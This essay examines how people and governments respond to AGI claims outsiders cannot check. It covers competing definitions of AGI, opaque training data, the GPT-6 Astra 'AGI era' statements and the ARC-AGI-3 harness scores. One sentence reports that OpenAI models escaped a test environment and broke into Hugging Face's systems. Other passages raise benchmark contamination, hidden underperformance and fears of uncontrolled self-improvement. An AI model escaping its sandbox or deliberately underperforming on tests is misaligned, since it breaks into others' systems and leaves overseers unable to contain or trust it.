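# How society and governments might react to an AGI claim that outsiders cannot verify

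## What is an AGI claim, and when can outsiders not check it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, but researchers share no exact definition of it and no test for it. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. In those years, only a small group on the edge of the field pursued the idea. Goertzel remembers that people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase", according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Today several of the best-funded AI companies name AGI as their goal.

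An AGI claim is a public statement by a company, a state or a senior figure that AGI now exists. An outsider is anyone without the claimant's access to the system, its training records and its internal tests, which means nearly all scientists, investors and journalists, and most governments. Some claims come with long technical reports, while others are just a short social media post. For example, Elon Musk posted that "undeniable superintelligence" (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) had arrived. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) noted that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

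Outsiders may be unable to check an AGI claim because they cannot examine the system, or because people disagree about what would count as AGI. These obstacles are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

### Three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris et al., 2023), says this definition offers something to measure but has two faults. Some tasks that need intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. Economic value also seems to require deployment, so if the law or public resistance kept a capable system off the market, there would be no value to measure.

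In their own scheme, Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A system that is Competent on most cognitive tasks is a "Competent AGI", which they think best fits most earlier uses of the term "AGI". They place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional. They do not propose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models), and they decline to say what share of tasks a system would have to pass.

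*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design IQ tests, and divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% is AGI. The paper's October 2025 scores were 27% for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 57% for its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

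A system could earn full marks on nine of those abilities and zero on long-term memory storage. It would score 90%, so it would not be AGI by that definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a form of "amnesia" despite its high score. Its owner could still rent it out to draft contracts and write software. If it beat humans at most of the work that people pay for, it would satisfy the Charter. It is harder to place among the DeepMind levels, because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality but do not settle which tasks a system must always pass.

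Conversely, a system could score 100% on the Hendrycks scale and still fail the Charter's test. That score requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and a system with those abilities need not be as good as practicing surgeons or tax lawyers at their jobs. It might also miss the Competent level, because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this consequence and describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI".

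*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) runs a more formal version of the same exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could certify the claim. Definitions based on capability levels, a psychological profile or how efficiently a system picks up new skills did not, and economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labor. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Still, the definitions do seem to count different things, and more evidence about a system cannot by itself settle which of those things should count.

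The definitions also change. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a looser standard than the Charter's. In April 2026 its chief executive published new principles, which heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), read as putting less weight on AGI than the Charter had. Google DeepMind's comparison group in 2023 was adults skilled at the task, but its later proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus co-signed the Hendrycks definition, but Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complained that he later argued from a different set of ten requirements, which he had set out for a bet. Other proposals use economic thresholds instead of cognitive ones. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organization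 that evaluates AI models, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP among the thresholds people use.

Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived. The timing of that announcement can change company valuations and trigger or defer regulation.

### What outsiders see

When a company announces a powerful new model, outsiders usually get some benchmark scores, a few demonstrations and statements from staff. The company chooses all of these. If it tests the model on forty benchmarks, it can publish only the best twelve, and its demonstrations show tasks it already knew the model could do.

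An AI system's test score may depend on parts that outsiders cannot see. A modern system consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools and memory during a test. Burnell and colleagues compare this to a person who seems more intelligent once they have a calculator. They still favor testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may be impossible to separate. An outsider may therefore not know which part produced the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread an enormous document each time or look facts up with a search tool, which can look like memory to an outsider.

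Training data is the most important thing outsiders cannot see. If it included the test questions, or close variants of them, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way. Outsiders could check for overlap by searching the training data, but companies rarely let them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found training data to be the most opaque area, as in both earlier editions. Companies are nearly as secretive about computing power. Of the 14 companies in the index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run used, and neither is among the companies most likely to make a serious AGI claim.

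Outsiders also don't see the failed runs. Burnell and colleagues note that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, particularly a complex one. Someone who sees one success in a video therefore can't tell whether the system succeeds every time or needed thirty attempts.

A finished proof or working program also doesn't show how much people helped the system. Someone may have chosen a problem that suited it, restarted it when it went wrong, or pointed to the faulty step. This help matters especially for AGI claims, because the Charter's definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

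The last gap is the unreleased model. Outsiders test what a company sells, and the company may have something better in the building.

### The two obstacles together

Either obstacle can occur without the other, which gives four situations.

| | Criterion agreed | Criterion disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **System open to testing** | A free chess program that is said to beat any human | The 2023 claim that public chatbots were already AGI |
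| **System closed to testing** | An imagined lab whose forthcoming model equals a million top programmers | A Tokyo startup's "AGI-capable" model, announced in December 2025 |

Morris and colleagues list Stockfish, a chess program, among systems that are superhuman at one narrow task. Anybody can download it and play against it, and nobody disputes what counts as checkmate. No AGI claim can be checked in the same way, because there is no general agreement on a criterion for AGI.

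OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract that set out how an AGI claim would be verified. It defined AGI and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had met the definition (Willison, 2026). The agreement bound only the two companies. It also gave both a stake in the panel's decision, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies ended the arrangement in April 2026.

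In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were AGI because they could handle an open-ended range of tasks, including ones nobody had trained them for. Morris and colleagues considered the same chatbots and rated them Emerging, the lowest level of AI on their scale. Both groups could use the models as much as they liked. The argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is also partly about the label, since researchers who have used the model still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Further testing would show more clearly what these systems can do, but it would not settle what to call them.

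The imagined lab comes from Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organization. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading lab announced that its forthcoming model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of humans. This is narrower than an AGI claim, so it is easier to check in principle. People could more or less agree on a trial against real programmers, though they would need access to the model to run it.

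The startup, Integral AI (2025), announced in a press release what it called the world's first AGI-capable model. It wrote its own criteria for AGI, under which a system should learn new skills on its own, do so safely, and use about as much energy as a human would to learn the same thing. None of the three definitions above includes energy use. Integral AI also advertised an interactive sandbox, but a company that builds its own sandbox chooses what visitors can see in it. *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI*, a post on the blog of the hosting company HostZealot and a weak source, found no support for the claim beyond Integral AI's own press release.

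This last cell, where outsiders lack both an agreed definition of AGI and adequate access to the system, is the hardest because each obstacle makes the other harder to remove. If the claimant offers outsiders a week with the system, whether that helps depends on the criterion. Testing long-term memory takes repeated sessions with delays between them, and testing the Charter's definition takes evidence from real workplaces, probably over months. Outsiders who disagree about what AGI is will not know what access to ask for, and the claimant can grant access that looks generous but doesn't allow the relevant tests.

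Trying to agree on a definition of AGI before checking the results also causes problems. The claimant has seen its own results and outsiders haven't, so it can argue for whichever definition its system meets. It would also be hard to tell whether skeptics thought the results were false or accepted them and rejected the label, because the two positions sound much the same in public.

### Who is making the claim

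Outsiders have the most evidence to judge an AGI claim when it comes from a leading company. They can test the company's earlier models, see whether its past announcements held up, and consider whether the claimed system is a plausible next step. Customers may get the system within weeks. But the company has a large financial stake in the claim, and a good record with ordinary products is only indirect evidence that it has built AGI.

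When a little-known company makes the claim, outsiders may have no earlier system to compare and no independent scores. Integral AI's release relied on its founder's years at Google, which is some evidence of his ability but very little of the model's. But a small company with a real breakthrough has strong reasons to let respected testers examine its system, so a refusal would probably count against it more than against a large developer with secrets to protect.

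A foreign state can withhold almost all the evidence outsiders would need to check its claim. It may have no product to try, and its scientists may not be free to talk. Another government's intelligence services might know more than the public about the state's computing centers or personnel, but they might be unable to publish what they know. A state might exaggerate to impress its rivals or keep quiet to avoid alarming them. Mitre warned the senators that perceptions of a rival's capabilities could matter as much as the capabilities themselves, so a state's claim may have effects long before anyone checks it.

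A leak is unusual because nobody with authority has claimed anything. Outsiders must first work out whether the documents are genuine. If they are, they may contain what an official announcement leaves out, such as failed runs or the results of an unreleased model. But somebody chose which pages to leak, and one impressive internal result can mislead as badly as a press release if the many ordinary results around it are missing. If the developer denies what the documents suggest, outsiders have to judge the denial too.

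### When a developer denies or hides it

A developer might also build a system that meets some reasonable definition of AGI and deny it or say nothing. Its motives could be respectable, such as safety and security. OpenAI's 2018 Charter predicted that these concerns would lead the company to publish less of its research. The developer could also want to keep a commercial lead or avoid regulators.

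Whether a system kept inside a laboratory counts as AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so a secret model could be AGI. They were careful to write that no *public* system had reached the Competent level. Under a definition that requires economic results, a secret model would not qualify until somebody put it to work.

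It is harder to check whether a company is hiding AGI than to check a claim to have it, because a company that claims AGI can at least be challenged to demonstrate it. A company that truthfully denies having AGI has no such system to show inspectors, and its released models are evidence only of what it chose to release. Even testing the right model may not help, because a low score is evidence of inability only if the developer was trying to get a high one.

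The disputed criterion also lets a developer deny having AGI without lying. A system that performs at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, is a Competent AGI by the DeepMind levels. Yet its developer could truthfully tell a parliament that the company has nothing that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

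## How have people reacted to the AGI claims made so far?

OpenAI has neither denied having AGI nor formally claimed it, and its leaders' statements have fallen somewhere in between. Executives at other companies have made blunter claims about systems they did not build. Most replies have been about what the words mean and what the speaker stands to gain. Politicians also responded in November 2026, after an executive wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it.

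### September 2026: "Welcome to the AGI era"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly changed how he talks about AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he no longer found the term useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs (TechYes, *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*).

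In a podcast interview released on 1 September 2026, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. But he also said it was "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and decide it was already there. When the host asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

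Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. If people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He went further with the Washington Post, leaving it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified but then adding "I think we're there", as repeated in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

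When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman didn't say yes. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His parting words to the reporters were "Welcome to the AGI era."

These statements differ a lot in strength. "I think we're there" is one man's opinion that Astra is AGI. The remark about looking back is a prediction of what people will say later, so nobody can check it yet, and "the AGI era" could mean almost anything. OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their expert panel in April, so Brockman could use the term "AGI" without triggering a review. OpenAI's official account avoided the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, promised "a new generation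 of intelligence" and listed test scores.

Brockman's main evidence was that Astra could use a computer the way a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said this mattered because earlier AI systems could operate software only if somebody had written a connector for it, and a lot of software had none. A model that reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software. Brockman also posted that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI systems with humans on unfamiliar tasks.

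This evidence fits some definitions of AGI better than others. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using OpenAI's looser definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Meeting the Charter's definition would have required evidence about paid work, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

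The Stratechery interview also shows how two people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, whereas current systems write notes on a scratchpad and reread them. Brockman considered this a detail, because he cared about whether the system behaves like something that can learn and adapt, not where it stores what it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the scratchpad a "capability contortion", a workaround for missing long-term memory.

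On launch day, Siegler predicted that every headline would carry the "AGI era" quote, that nothing would change overnight, and that the announcement would feed the backlash against AI. The Next Web's headline that day left out Brockman's hedges and had him saying "AGI has arrived", a more definite claim than any it quoted from him.

On Saturday 5 September, Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data center builder Crusoe, posted that the milestone made Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built OpenAI's campus there. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied on Sunday that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and wrote, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." He congratulated the OpenAI team and added, "400K GPUs coming online next". Huang's post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*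 printed in full, had more than 10 million views by Monday morning.

Huang's evidence was a chip count and a timeline, which describe what went into Astra and how quickly OpenAI developed it but don't show what the model can do. The chip count was also doubtful, because Huang had deleted an earlier version of the post that put it at 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang didn't define AGI either, although he had previously offered at least two definitions: the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and top scores on professional exams across many fields.

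### The first week of replies

Many of the first replies were about Huang himself. The head of a cryptocurrency company called him the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist, asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and the 400,000 chips in his post are future sales. TechRadar called AGI an "investment buzzword" and saw more than a hint of that in the post. As The Next Web pointed out, Huang's incentive doesn't make the claim false. But he would have had reason to post the same words about a somewhat weaker model, so outsiders can learn little about this model from his post.

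In an essay published the same Sunday, by contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

Researchers outside OpenAI mostly rejected the claim or objected to how the company defined AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people failed to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies how to evaluate AI, said OpenAI's definitions were too loose to measure anything. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, and at what. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress in Astra but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

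Only ARC Prize reported a test of Astra. Walsh predicted what tests would find, and Johnson argued from definitions. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He described his own experiment with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, in which the model moved his playlists from one music service to another but needed three hours of supervision.

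Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that on launch day OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". For a short time, most people were reacting to a system they could not use. They had the company's scores, a video of Astra formatting a contract and building a game, and Brockman's word. If Astra is any guide, people will take positions on an AGI claim within hours, whether or not they can test it.

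Outsiders lacked access only briefly, and the main obstacle to judging the claim was the lack of a settled test or definition of AGI. ARC Prize published its own results on launch day, and customers were due to get the model within days. OpenAI would not discuss the model's architecture, and the public versions blocked its most advanced cyber capabilities. But Walsh doubted that any single test for AGI could exist, and Johnson thought the term too unstable to support a verdict either way. Neither was asking OpenAI for more access. The September episode is therefore good evidence about how people argue over a disputed criterion, but much weaker evidence about how they would behave if a company announced AGI and kept the system closed to outsiders for a year.

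### November 2026: from AGI to superintelligence

By November people had moved on to arguing about superintelligence. On Friday 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Nobody had independently checked the proof when Elon Musk and Alexandr Wang began drawing conclusions from it that weekend.

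On Sunday Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has a large stake in the AI business, wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human abilities and technological change speeds up enormously. Musk was replying to a joke that a question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. The quotation is from Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. El Cronista has "undeniable" instead of "unequivocal", probably because it translated the post into Spanish and back.

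The post offered no evidence, but Musk presumably had in mind the Riemann proof, which he had described the day before as a feat of superintelligence. He may not have meant the word in its strict sense. That Sunday he also wrote that SpaceX had landed a spacecraft without AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He seems to use "SI" there where most people would write "AI". The White House had been using "superintelligence" in that broad way since September.

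Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) gives his reply in full. LeCun said there is still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence."

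LeCun listed things machines still can't do and did not address the proof. He was denying that brilliance in mathematics is enough for AGI, so his objection would stand even if every line of the proof were correct. The people who answered him attacked the comparison. One said the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. Another said driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than humans, whatever "level 5" means. A third compared him to people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Within a day they were arguing about the criterion for AGI, although the result that had started the argument was still unconfirmed.

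Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer, posted a much longer statement that same Sunday. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, which is a forecast rather than a claim that it already exists. Unlike Musk, he set out an argument:

1. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model earned a top score on a difficult American mathematics competition. Wang took this to mean that AI already had more raw reasoning ability than everyday engineering and business require.
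2. Over the next two years, models improved greatly at coding, cybersecurity and working on their own. He inferred that what they had lacked in 2024 was specialized knowledge and context.
3. The Riemann hypothesis is harder, in his view, than the central problems of nearly any other field. An AI that can solve it therefore has enough intelligence for those fields too.
4. The remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". As people remove them, models will become able to automate AI research and improve themselves.

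The third step of the argument holds only if all intellectual problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. LeCun's examples suggest they can't, since something nearly every teenager manages can be harder for a machine than a problem mathematicians failed to solve for 167 years. The step also depends on how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the AI through the proof before it began to leave him "in awe".

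Wang's warning depends above all on the proof being right. Giella presents it as conditional on that, but Wang's words do not sound conditional as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*: "It is hard to overstate the magnitude of discovery that we have just witnessed".

The rest of Wang's post was a warning. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself without limits. He wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences, and criticized colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

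The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, formerly President Obama's chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the leading labs from handing control to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, argued that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. After the backlash, Wang wrote that the path he had described was not inevitable. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on serving customers.

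In these replies, no one asked whether the proof was correct or whether Wang's argument followed from it. Favreau and Ansari wanted politicians to act, and Kelly wanted a far stronger reaction than earlier warnings had received. In September, by contrast, most replies were about whether the label fitted. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang had described a danger, and people can think a danger worth acting on without being sure it is real. However, journalists choose which replies to quote, and a famous person calling for action makes a better story than someone who wants to wait for the referees.

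Altman has since made another large promise about models outsiders can't see, saying on 1 December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

### Did the claims themselves change anything?

Calls to slow AI development and new measures from the White House came within weeks of Brockman's and Huang's AGI claims in early September, but the claims may not have caused them. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release after finding that it might have dangerous cyber capabilities, and Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch. A government that tightened its rules in late September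 could have been responding to any of these events, and the break-in is a more obvious reason for new rules than an AGI claim made at a press briefing.

There was even more competing news in November. Wang posted during a weekend when investors were also taking in Anthropic's stock market listing and Huang's resignation from Nvidia. The company reversed the resignation on Monday morning. The Nasdaq stock index had just lost its entire gain for the year.

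Some of the people who reacted to Wang had also made up their minds long before. In September, Ansari and 40 other representatives had called on President Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety, so Wang's post can't have been the source of her position, though it gave her an occasion to repeat it. Kelly listed earlier warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and Musk. If public figures are becoming more willing to act, it may be because such warnings have accumulated rather than because of any single post.

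The reactions that can be tied to the claims with some confidence are modest, consisting of posts, news stories and expert comments. Nvidia's share price fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, but this may not have been a reaction to it, since shares in several companies that depend more heavily on OpenAI rose.

### Earlier claims, and whether standing explains the difference

Huang had declared AGI before, twice by Roytburg's count. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to build and run a very valuable company, and Huang said now. "I think we've achieved AGI," he said. Roytburg gives the hypothetical company's value as $1 billion, while BestHub's *Jensen Huang Says 'We've Achieved AGI'*, a less reliable page, gives $10 billion.

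Huang's evidence in March was OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents that had suddenly become popular. According to BestHub, he suggested that someone might use such agents to create a viral app. He then weakened the claim, saying that the excitement might fade after a few months and that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia. ScatterAI (2026), a small website, called the remark a "strategic provocation" and noted that he was not a disinterested observer. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%.

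The Tokyo startup Integral AI seems to have drawn little attention when it claimed to have AGI in December 2025. Its claim was in some ways more serious than Huang's, since it came with stated criteria and a sandbox for visitors, but nobody outside the company is known to have backed it.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and as he was returning to his job, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board to warn it about a powerful discovery. Some people at the company reportedly thought that the project, called Q*, could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The system could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. The story spread around the world, even though Reuters had not seen the letter and OpenAI published nothing that would have let outsiders judge the project. In a Stratechery interview, Brockman attributed the crisis of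 2023 to tensions between people and said the causes were not "the more interesting technological things". He wasn't asked about Q*, and he has a reason to prefer an ordinary explanation.

The companies' reputations explain much of the difference between these two cases. Few people seem to have cared about Integral AI's formal claim, but a second-hand account of a letter was enough to draw attention to OpenAI, even though nobody there had claimed anything in public. It is reasonable to pay more attention to OpenAI, because a company that has already built leading models is more likely to build the next one. But the evidence was thin in both cases, so the amount of attention was a poor guide to its quality. The Q* rumor was also helped by seeming to explain a boardroom dispute that reporters were already covering.

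Lochmiller and Huang are a closer comparison, since they made practically the same claim about the same model within a day of each other, and both had money at stake. Here too, the more prominent speaker got the attention, though he had no better evidence. Huang's version made the headlines, and the coverage mentions Lochmiller mainly as the man Huang was answering.

But Huang was just as prominent in March as in September. His September claim named a model released three days earlier, and the president of the company that made it had already used the word. His March remark was about AI agents in general, and he had half withdrawn it by the end of his answer. Prominence seems to help a claim get heard, but a specific new system gives people much more to argue about.

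A speaker's position in the industry doesn't always make people more likely to believe the claim. Huang's admirers trusted him because he supplies the industry, and his critics distrusted him for the same reason. Wang's position helped him more. Kelly began her post by pointing out that he leads Meta's superintelligence lab, and she treated this as a reason to take him seriously. A warning about one's own industry also sounds more like an admission than a sales pitch. Yet Wang had no special access to the work he was describing, and the proof of what Claude had done came from Anthropic, a competitor. Hindustan Times pointed out that Meta's own models were behind in its headline, *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

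## Why would experts fail to agree at first?

Testing a machine might not end an argument about what it can do. In 1985 the British sociologist Harry Collins described one reason why. Scientists judge a test by whether it gives the right answer, but when they are looking for something new, they disagree about what the right answer is. Each side then trusts the tests that support its view. Collins called this circle the "experimenter's regress".

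His main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were worse than his, and nobody could tell which because there was no confirmed wave to test a detector against.

By 1975, according to Nautilus, the physicists had agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, partly because he had found matching signals in two sets of data recorded four hours apart. Weber did not accept their criticisms. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin later argued that the case was unusual. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* explains that experimenters usually calibrate an instrument by feeding it a substitute signal they already understand. If the instrument fails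 to detect that signal, it is faulty, whatever anyone believes about the discovery.

Researchers have no machine that they all accept as AGI to calibrate their tests on, so they use humans instead. Nearly everyone agrees that humans have general intelligence, so a test that ordinary people fail can't be a good test of it. But a test that works on humans may not work on machines, because a machine might get the same score by a method that is useless for other tasks.

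### Two scores for one model

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and says humans can solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

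The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management, Astra also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long sessions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
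| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

ARC Prize treats both figures as valid measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

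OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8%. The model had solved an old problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, so two OpenAI researchers wondered whether the test was at fault. The regress starts when people doubt a test because its result doesn't fit what they already believe.

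But the researchers then came closer to what Franklin had in mind by reading through the model's attempts. They found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they fixed both faults, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. That is good evidence that forgetting had held the model back, but it doesn't settle whether a fair test of general intelligence should supply the memory. One could argue that the Standard harness is like an exam in which the candidate loses their train of thought after every question, or that deciding what to write down is part of the skill.

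A developer also has more reason to look for faults in a test when the score is embarrassing. OpenAI examined a 7.8% result move by move, and any company would be unlikely to examine a 99.9% result as suspiciously.

Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The article also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every level. Anyone who takes Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI should therefore also count Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness as AGI.

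ARC Prize doesn't think that either of Astra's scores proves AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test only a small part of that. Unlike most problems outside a game, they have fixed rules and goals. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told OpenAI for the launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but that claim covers only the benchmark. His colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

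ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people to learn a game, but with the adapter Astra used fewer than the typical human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is now thinking about harder benchmarks. Someone who already believes Astra is AGI could see this as replacing the test as soon as a machine passes it. ARC Prize has always said openly that each new version is meant to measure whatever gap remains, but this means that no version could ever have confirmed that a system is AGI.

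### The verdicts on Astra

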